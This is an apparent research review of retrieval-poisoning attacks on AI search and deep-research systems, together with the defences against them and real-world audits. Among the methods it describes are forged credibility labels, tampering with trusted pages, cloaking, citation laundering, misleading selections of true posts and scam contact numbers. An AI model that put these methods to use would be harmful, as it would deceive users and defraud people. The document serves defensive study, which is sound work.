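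The trust score failed even though every planted document carried a "poisoned" tag that identified it to the system. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since identifying those documents is the problem the defence is supposed to solve. The agreement term offset the tag, because planted documents that make the same claim share a lot of wording and so raise each other's scores. On Natural Questions, planted documents began to score higher on agreement than honest ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO.

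The attack succeeded on 13% of Natural Questions items when one of the five documents was planted, and on 42% when two were. The 13% rate is below the 24% break-even rate, so five sources would be safer than one. However, it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the trust score rather than the models themselves.

### Forged labels and altered pages

If a system takes the source label from the page itself, an attacker can choose the label. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's formula, labelling the forum post as peer-reviewed raises its score from 0.32 to 0.76, above the government page's 0.54. In their tests, misleading documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress.

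Checking labels doesn't help when someone alters a page on a trusted site, because the label is still accurate. Luo and colleagues point out that source scoring treats the publisher's identity as a sign that the content is credible, so an attacker who edits someone else's page benefits from that publisher's credibility. In TriShieldRAG, a document from an approved source scores at least 0.45 even if its agreement and relevance are zero. Mohanty and colleagues present this minimum as a guarantee that the system never drops an honest document from an approved source, but it also protects altered documents from that source.

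Updating source weights from experience could make this worse. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted the weights after each question, using feedback based on the correct labels. After ten questions, the weight for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995. If someone then altered a government page, the site's good record would make the alteration more influential.

Cryptography can reveal some alterations. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes a system that stores a hash of each document on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can change unnoticed. A committee of experts scores the document, and anyone can later recompute the ranking to check it. The paper also describes an earlier scheme, Proof-Carrying Answers, which signs every passage and releases a claim only if all its supporting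 passages pass the check.

Such a system would detect if an insider altered a news story after registration, but not if the story was already false when the newspaper published it. The TrustRAG paper states that a high score reflects the committee's approval and doesn't mean that the content is true. On the open web, honest publishers often update their pages, so a changed hash is a reason to check the page again but doesn't prove tampering.

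### Tagging ideas that came from a single site

Provenance can also include how an agent came to look for a page. Luo and colleagues used this in November 2026 to defend against agenda seeding, in which an attacker invents a criterion for comparing products. Their system tags any follow-up search that contains a named concept only one site has mentioned so far. It then labels the pages found that way and tells the agent not to let claims supported only by those pages decide the conclusion. The reasoning is that pages found by searching for one site's term will mention the term, so they don't independently confirm that it matters.

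The tagging stopped 8 of the 32 attacks that had succeeded without it and let no new ones succeed, lowering the success rate from 20% to 15%. It also added hardly any text for the agent to process. But it applied in only 21% of the attacked runs, partly because the attacker's pages often appeared in the first round of searching.

Luo and colleagues then tested an attacker who introduced the criterion on two sites instead of one. Tagging lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system counted websites, but the same attacker controlled both. The researchers suggest looking at links between publishers, each page's history and when a claim first appeared. That evidence would be harder to fake, though an operator would have to collect it for every site the agent might visit.

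### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

An investigator usually starts with a complaint about a wrong answer. RAGForensics, a method from 2025, works only after someone has noticed such an error. It uses a language model to search the database for the texts that could have produced the answer, so that the operator can remove them.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, from June 2026, describes a detector called TRACE that runs before the model answers. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document pushes the model towards giving an answer:

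influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the document, y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and P is the probability that the model continues with that phrase. The gradient, ∇, measures how sharply this probability would change if the model's numerical representation of token i changed slightly.

TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several documents. Suppose an attacker has planted five documents that name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive, and "Cook" is highly influential in four of them. TRACE then repeats the calculation with "Cook" in place of the original phrase. If the same influential words still recur across documents, it raises an alarm. An investigator can often tell from these words which false answer the attacker wanted.

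The paper compared the two methods on PoisonedRAG attacks, using three small open models and three question collections.

| Method | Attacks detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, sensitive setting | 95–100% | 1.0–9.1 seconds |
| RAGForensics | 85–99% | 5.4–17.2 seconds |

TRACE's developers used their own version of RAGForensics in the comparison, and it might do better with a stronger model. The sensitive setting also favours detecting attacks over avoiding false alarms. With a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks, identified the attacker's answer in 81% and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. The strictest reported setting cut false alarms to about 8%.

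Even a modest rate of false alarms is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 questions are poisoned. With the balanced setting, TRACE would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in sixteen would be real. The paper therefore recommends TRACE as a first screen, followed by a more careful check.

TRACE also can't distinguish planted agreement from honest agreement. On 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the right answer, it raised a false alarm in 39% of cases. It flags the same kind of agreement that people who favour more sources take as a sign that the answer is right. A single planted document doesn't produce the repetition that TRACE detects. Calculating gradients also requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model through an online service couldn't use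 the method.

Deleting the poisoned text may not end the problem. Mohanty and colleagues note that some systems store finished answers for reuse, and a stored answer can outlast the document that caused it. An investigator therefore also needs to know which other answers used the same record.

### What a citation tells the reader

Readers normally can't see these internal records, so they depend on citations, which can expose a poisoned source. For example, if a report names a supplier and cites a short anonymous review, a reader who opens the link can see how weak the evidence is.

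A citation to a poisoned page can make a false claim look better supported than it is. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. A false claim in a long report sits among dozens of properly sourced statements and gains credibility from them. If a report has 40 citations and a reader opens two at random, the chance of opening the one poisoned page is 5%. The reader would still have to recognise that something was wrong with it.

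Whether citations make contamination visible depends heavily on how often people open them. Luo and colleagues say that readers are unlikely to check any particular citation, which is plausible, but they offer no measurement and call for research on how people read and trust long reports. On citation accuracy, they cite a 2023 study of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The systems have changed so much since then that this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

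More accurate citations wouldn't solve the problem. A citation checker compares a sentence with the page it cites, so a false claim copied accurately from a poisoned page passes. A citation also doesn't show that the page influenced the conclusion. For example, Luo and colleagues' agents cited promotional pages but seldom followed them.

The page a reader opens may also differ from the one the agent read. A website can show one version of a page to automated visitors and another to people, a technique called cloaking that spammers have long used against search engines. A reader who follows the citation would find nothing wrong. None of the 34 studies at the core of Luo and colleagues' survey specifically examined cloaking against research agents. If the link doesn't open, the reader can't tell whether the model invented it, the owner deleted the page, or the site had shown the agent something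 different.

### What to record from collection to the final sentence

These failures suggest that a system should save more than a web address at each step, because the text at that address can change and the address doesn't show where the claim originally came from.

| Step | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The query, and the page that prompted it | Whether one site led the agent to the others |
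| Collecting | The publisher, the time and the exact text received | Whether the page changed later or differed for human visitors |
| Identifying the origin | The person, measurement or document behind the claim, or "unknown" | Whether several records repeat one origin |
| Taking notes | A link from each note to the original passage | Whether the summary changed the claim |
| Writing | The passages for and against each sentence | Which sentences to correct if a record proves false |

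If the company later withdraws the 20-hour battery life claimed in its press release, this history would let the operator find all five reprints and every report that relied on them. With ordinary citations, the operator would find only the reports that cite a page already known to be wrong.

Luo and colleagues propose putting some of this information into the reports themselves, including edit histories and publishers' identities. They also suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the versions, which could reveal cloaking. The origin would often remain unknown because the text doesn't always show it, but marking it as unknown would warn readers against counting reprints as separate confirmations.

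The system should record which evidence supports each sentence as it writes. In the multi-agent system that Anthropic described, a separate agent adds citations after the report is finished. That agent may cite a page that supports a sentence but isn't where the claim came from. If a poisoned page and an honest page make the same claim, citing only the honest page hides the contamination.

Detailed records also help operators judge their defences. Mohanty and colleagues found how much TriShieldRAG depended on its formatting check only because they had logged what each layer did on every question.

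### Whether reports disclose disagreement

A report could also alert readers to disagreements among its sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how well reports do this. A program splits a report into individual claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with every source document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. Acknowledging an exception can prevent this. For example, a document about severe allergies contradicts "everyone should get vaccinated" but not "most people should get vaccinated, except those with certain allergies."

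The researchers gave three models 100 sets of documents on contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims, so lower figures are better.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Short instruction to be cautious | Detailed rules on handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
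| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims were contradicted by at least one source, and instructions hardly reduced that share. These figures may overstate the problem in reports written under detailed rules. If a report says that one source supports a claim and another disputes it, the program may split this into two claims and count both as one-sided.

Telling the model about specific conflicts worked better than general advice. Researchers had four models use web search to answer questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer accurately. A program then pointed out conflicts in the evidence, and the models answered again. Accuracy rose from 81–85% to 83–89%. On the questions where the program found a conflict, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and changed only 2% to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

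That test used no poisoned documents, and the method treats all documents as equally reliable. One model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said otherwise. As with other checks for contradictions, one planted document can make a settled question look disputed, and the method misses false claims that no genuine page mentions.

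Checking every claim against every document is slow, too. In the researchers' tests, it took Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10 seconds per claim. At that rate, checking 100 claims in a report one at a time would take about a quarter of an hour.

### True evidence that supports a misleading conclusion

An attacker can use only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a selection of true posts could lead an AI agent to believe a rumour. The researchers used a language model to choose and arrange posts about six news events so that the rumour seemed to follow, without presenting it as established fact.

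One set of posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In a case about a siege in Sydney, a count of 13 people became a count of 13 hostages.

The researchers tested 1,090 rumours on 14 models. Each agent first summarised the posts without seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. On average, commercial models accepted 74% of the rumours and open models accepted 70%. Some of the rumours may have been true, so these rates measure how often the agents accepted a claim without enough evidence.

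Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem. A majority vote among five agents still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the posts and all five agents' reports accepted 58% to 70%. The agents' agreement added no independent evidence, just as it adds none when they have all read the same poisoned page.

A citation checker that looks only at individual facts would find nothing wrong here, since each post is true and the report can quote it accurately. In a separate test with six open models, Hu and colleagues traced influence by removing the post that, when read alone, had most increased the model's belief in the rumour. This reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of 223 sets of posts, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But in artificial examples where the researchers knew the facts, valid evidence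 produced similar patterns of influence. Tracing influence can therefore identify the post that changed the model's conclusion, but it can't show whether the change was justified.

The researchers therefore built a check called Grounded Monitor. A language model labels each post by whether, if true, it would establish the claim, make it plausible without establishing it, weaken it, or have no bearing on it. The monitor raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim that no single post establishes. It flagged 91% of the misleading selections and 4% of ordinary, chronological sets of posts about the same events. Telling agents the result raised their decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models.

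The monitor has more trouble with sound claims presented in the same persuasive way. Hu and colleagues tested 80 claims that were not rumours, and only 39% had a post that directly established the claim, compared with 6% of the rumours. Direct support is therefore useful evidence, but many sound claims lack it too. In the supplier task from *DRNOISE*, for example, a rule that accepted only directly stated conclusions would reject the right supplier and accept the wrong one named in the planted review.

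## How much contamination has been found outside the laboratory

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers wrote the false records and put them where the system would find them. There is less evidence from live products. Demonstrations, in which someone plants a harmless falsehood to see whether AI systems repeat it, show that an attack can work. Campaigns that have been discovered show that people are attempting such attacks for gain. Audits ask several products a fixed list of questions and count the bad answers, so they give a rate, but only for those questions.

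A wrong answer is a failure of aggregation only if the model also received honest sources and still repeated the false claim. If the poisoned page was the only one on the subject, there was nothing to combine, and a majority vote would have given the same wrong answer. Reports from the field rarely include the sources the model received, so readers usually have to infer them from what was on the web at the time.

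### A hot-dog championship that never happened

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. The article put Germain first, citing a win at an invented South Dakota championship. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the idea came from a tip that people all over the internet were manipulating AI answers this way. The site had little traffic, but within about a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking.

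Schneier (2026) discussed the stunt in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but that title is misleading because the models' training didn't change. According to Futurism, the trick works when a chatbot searches the web for something its training data doesn't cover. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* adds that the topic was easy to dominate because search interest in it was a flat line.

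Researchers who study search engines call a question with few or no honest sources a data void. Nobody had written an accurate ranking of journalists by hot dogs eaten, so Germain's page had no competition. The stunt is good evidence that these products would accept a lone, obscure source on a trivial subject, but it doesn't show whether one page can outweigh several honest ones.

A later answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, is more relevant to outvoting. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog posted it on February 25. It described the article as a deliberate fake and explained the experiment. By then, news coverage of the hoax had filled the gap in sources on the topic. This is a single answer, and Grok may never have repeated the original page's claims, but it fits the view that honest pages can correct an answer once they exist. Those pages outnumbered the false one and also identified it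 as false.

### Fake customer-service numbers

By contrast, a company is an honest source for its own phone number. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign to get AI assistants to recommend scam phone numbers as official airline contacts. The attackers had put the numbers on blogs and on compromised government and university websites.

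In several of Aurascape's tests, the assistant gave the correct airline number even though it had drawn on pages containing scam numbers. The company's researchers warn that more of the planted numbers will eventually appear in answers. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the assistants gave right and wrong numbers.

A larger campaign became public in September 2026. Another security company, Vigilance Security, named it Dark Sourcery and linked it to 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and academic websites and on social media. Cached copies could still reach AI systems after a site deleted the original. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* puts the total at tens of thousands of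 pages with false contact details, login links or software updates. When the researchers called some of the phone numbers, people posing as support staff answered.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that the campaign impersonated, not the victims or the brands for which chatbots usually give a wrong number. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the figure comes from the security company's own research and isn't an independent census. The company, Vigilance Security, has a commercial interest in the problem, but that doesn't make the pages it found less real. The total extent of the campaign and the number of people it has cheated remain unknown.

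The researchers also reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. That variation means one screenshot can't show how often the problem occurs, but it's a poor reason to stop investigating, since anyone can estimate the rate by asking the same question a hundred times.

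At least one reported case led to a financial loss. An American business owner looked up the cruise line Royal Caribbean, called a number shown in Google's AI Overviews and reached a fake employee, who charged for a normally free service. DCOD's *Google AI Overviews désormais utilisé pour des arnaques* (2026) puts the loss at nearly $800.

These cases show that the system as a whole failed, but not whether the fault lay in retrieval or in how the model weighed the records. Royal Caribbean and the airlines publish contact details, so there was no void in the usual sense, but the false number may still not have competed with a real one. The search may not have returned the official page, or that page may not have answered the exact question. For example, a company that wants customers to cancel online might not list a number for cancelling by phone, and a scammer can supply one.

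Counting independent origins helps only partly here. A scam phone number posted on fifty sites has one origin, the scammer, but the official number also has one, the company, so giving each origin one vote produces a tie. The system should break the tie by recognising the company's own site and giving it priority, because the company is the authority on its own phone number. Scammers who plant their number on a university website exploit a cruder rule that trusts any respectable publisher on any subject.

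Other campaigns have sent people to fake websites. Microsoft found criminals imitating the sites of well-known PC utilities, including HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites* describes how people downloaded malware after following a chatbot's recommendation. The genuine programs have their own sites, so accurate sources existed here too. The article doesn't make clear how the criminals got chatbots to recommend the fakes.

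TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) covers fake shops that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found in ChatGPT's results in June 2026. One imitated the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley, which no longer had an official site to compete with the fake. Another imitated the homeware chain Dunelm, even though Dunelm did have an official site. The Dunelm case is more troubling for anyone who relies on honest sources to crowd out false ones.

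These reports, like the earlier one from moderators of supplement communities, show that attackers are active, but none of them gives the share of AI answers that are contaminated. To measure that share, someone would have to ask many products for the phone numbers of many companies and count the wrong answers.

### NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network

The best-known audits deal with propaganda. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name, is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and have hardly any human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

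Tweakers' *'Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws'* reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, using several kinds of prompt. Each chatbot gave three answers per claim, for a total of 450. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no information in 18.2%. Some of the debunking answers linked to Pravda sites, so a reader might take those sites for reliable sources.

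NewsGuard presented the result as a sign that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to learn in training or retrieve through search. The audit doesn't establish this. A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it retrieved a Pravda page, learned the claim in training, or was asked a question whose wording suggested it. A useful control would be to ask the same kinds of questions about false claims that nobody has published. If chatbots often repeated those too, the websites couldn't be the cause.

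### The data-void explanation

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own audit on April 22, 2025, a month after NewsGuard's report. They used 13 prompts on four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. To allow for random variation, they asked each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

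The prompts were of three types, and the citations were unevenly spread across them.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims closely matching Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Some of the specific claims concerned alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, a subject on which Pravda stories had details that mainstream coverage lacked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly when they have little else to cite. Chatbots didn't always cite Pravda even when given NewsGuard's prompts. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations for the question of whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social.

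The pattern supports the data-void explanation, but the evidence is narrower than the total of 416 answers suggests. Nearly all of the 34 citations came from Copilot, which answered each prompt eight times, so as few as five prompts could have produced them.

The explanation also accounts for the citations better than for the false answers. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, but the chatbot that cited Pravda was Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the models simply made things up, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses. Other websites, training data and the wording of the questions remain possible causes.

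Outside the laboratory, chatbots adopted the claim in roughly 12% of the answers exposed to it (four of 34), if a Pravda citation means that the page reached the model. This is below the 24% break-even rate for five sources and much lower than in most of the experiments. The estimate is uncertain because a chatbot may have read other Pravda pages without citing them. About a third of the other 30 answers presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which made the question look more open than it was.

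### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The mix of questions explains only a small part of the gap. Even if all 21 supporting answers came from the five prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report, the rate on those prompts would be 13%, still far below 33%.

The audits also used different chatbots, prompt wording and methods of classifying answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, so the second criticism must concern how it sorted particular answers. Outsiders can't settle this easily, because NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has given researchers newer prompts and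 false claims on request. Alyukov and colleagues published their materials, so their result is easier to check, though it rests on fewer claims and chatbots.

Grooming and data voids can both contribute to the same contaminated answer: a campaign plants a page, and the page succeeds because few other sources cover the subject. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up from a void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. The effect on the reader is much the same whether or not the attacker found the void on purpose.

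An attacker can also create a void by inventing a claim. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six repeated the made-up quotation as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. As with the invented software feature in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, accurate pages were unlikely to contradict the quotation until someone debunked it.

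The Decoder also mentions that after March 2025, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Blocking a list of websites removes those sources, but material from the same origin can still get in through others.

### The later audits

NewsGuard also runs a regular audit of false claims in the news, which isn't limited to Pravda. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard attributes much of the rise to web search, because chatbots with live search had stopped declining to answer and started drawing on unreliable websites. If that explanation is right, it supports the view that adding sources adds risk.

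Part of the rise came from the chatbots no longer refusing to answer. In August 2024, they declined 31% of the time, and 18 of every 69 answers they did give, or 26%, contained false claims. If they had answered every question, 26% of all responses would have contained false claims even if their accuracy had not declined. That accounts for about half of the increase. The other half could come from worse sources or harder questions.

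The results for individual chatbots are too noisy to explain the increase. The percentages suggest about 30 answers per chatbot, so one changed answer moves a score by more than three points. Perplexity debunked every false claim in 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later, but it was already a search product in 2024, so the addition of web search can't explain the change. Claude repeated the fewest false claims, at 10%, and Inflection's chatbot the most, at 57%.

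Even the combined rate of false answers and non-answers varies between rounds. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that it fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. The chatbots probably didn't improve that much in a month. Each round uses a small set of claims, so a few difficult ones can shift the result for every chatbot at once. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims in its January 2026 round and found that they repeated more than 28% of them.

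In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test, designed with NewsGuard, of six chatbots, with four ordinary search engines for comparison (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The 30 questions came from false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time (NPR, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

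One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Google's AI Overview and every chatbot given this question rejected the premise. The attack was major news, so many honest reports contradicted the false one. This is one of the clearer cases outside the laboratory of honest reports outweighing a false one, although the question itself may also have prompted the models to reject the premise.

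| Audit | Claims or questions | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 10 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | 11 | More than 28% repeated the claim |
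| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions on foreign propaganda | 6 | About 75% debunked the claim |

The questions and the scoring changed each time, so the table doesn't show a trend. For instance, an answer can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it.

### When honest pages were within reach

NPR's comparison of AI answers with search engines comes closest to separating a data void from a failure of aggregation. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information, which is much like a data void. It counted an AI answer as a failure if the answer didn't challenge the false narrative at all.

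By these measures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, though they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at roughly the same rates. In some cases they seem to have found honest information beyond the first page of results, or to have had enough background information to question the claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced several reports to one origin, pointing out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted by NPR, has also seen chatbots find a correction that existed only in Turkish, which shows that a question can be a void in English but not in another language.

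The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the search engines. This suggests that some summaries repeated a false narrative even though an honest page was on the first page of results. If so, these were failures of retrieval or aggregation, which the void explanation doesn't cover. The comparison isn't exact, because the summaries didn't appear for every question. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed to debunk the narrative most of the time.

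Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda. It's less convincing as a defence of the product, because someone who has just heard a rumour is quite likely to ask about it. It also applies less to the fake phone numbers, since asking how to contact an airline is an ordinary question.

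Audit questions also tend to become less useful once companies have seen them. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary, and Google had also updated some answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would show an improvement that might not extend to other questions. NPR also asked only in English, and results in other languages could be worse. It cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese.

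### What nobody has measured

Little academic research has tested live systems. Of the 34 studies in a survey that Luo and colleagues published in November 2026, 19 used simulated or offline collections, four inserted material into real search results, and 11 used the live web. Only nine dealt with deep-research systems. Four of those used the live web, but they studied other problems, such as invented references and harmful requests. None planted false content and followed it into a report from a commercial deep-research product.

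There is good reason for the gap, because planting a convincing falsehood on the live web could mislead real people. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined only the citations of commercial products. Zhu and colleagues used local files, which skipped the step in which the product has to find the false documents. Germain avoided the ethical problem by choosing a claim too silly to hurt anyone. Honest sources are unlikely to cover the subject of such a claim, so the method works best for testing voids.

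None of the studies covers attackers who control a search service, crawler or tool server either. Such an attacker could alter every record the service delivers, including those from honest websites, so if a system took a vote among ten records, all ten could have been altered. Only two of the studies considered even a weaker attacker, who can insert entries into a list of results.

Luo and colleagues left out news reports and security companies' blogs, so their count excludes discoveries like Dark Sourcery. Such discoveries involve real campaigns, but there is no known total from which to calculate how common contamination is. The academic studies do provide totals, though mostly under artificial conditions. Neither kind of evidence includes much about private company databases, where an insider could plant a false document and the company would have little reason to publicise it.

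### From laboratory success rates to real harm

A laboratory attack success rate answers the question of what happens once someone has prepared an attack on a particular question. To estimate harm, one also needs to know how often that is the case and what people do with the answer:

people misled = questions asked × share targeted × exposure × adoption × share of users who act on the answer

In laboratory tests, every question is one the attacker has targeted, and some tests also guarantee that the system sees the poisoned source. Luo and colleagues describe a benchmark called SafeSearch that inserts an unreliable website directly into the agent's search results, and its highest attack success rate was 90.5%. The audits also choose questions about falsehoods that someone is already spreading, so neither 33% nor 5% is the share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda.

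Suppose people ask a million questions and attackers have targeted one in a thousand. With 60% exposure and 50% adoption, roughly the laboratory rates for Co-STORM in the 13-word attack, 30% of the targeted questions, or 300, would get poisoned answers. If one user in ten acts on such an answer, 30 people are misled. If attackers have targeted only one question in 100,000, the same 30% success rate produces three poisoned answers, and probably nobody acts on them.

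No source estimates the share of questions targeted, and it must vary widely by subject. It's probably close to zero for school algebra and much higher for airline phone numbers. The last factor is also uncertain. Globes repeats a claim that 92% of users accept AI answers without checking them, but it doesn't name the studies behind that figure. The harm per case also varies, from a harmless joke about hot dogs to the loss of $800 or a computer infected with malware.

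Not knowing how common attacks are hardly affects the comparison between many sources and one, because the n × a rule doesn't depend on their frequency. But without knowing that frequency, an operator can't judge how much money to spend on defences.

The companies that run these products are in the best position to measure contamination. They could take a random sample of real questions, have people check the retrieved records as well as the answers, and publish how often poisoned content was present and how often the answer followed it. Alyukov and colleagues make a more modest request for aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would at least show how often people ask the kinds of questions that auditors choose.
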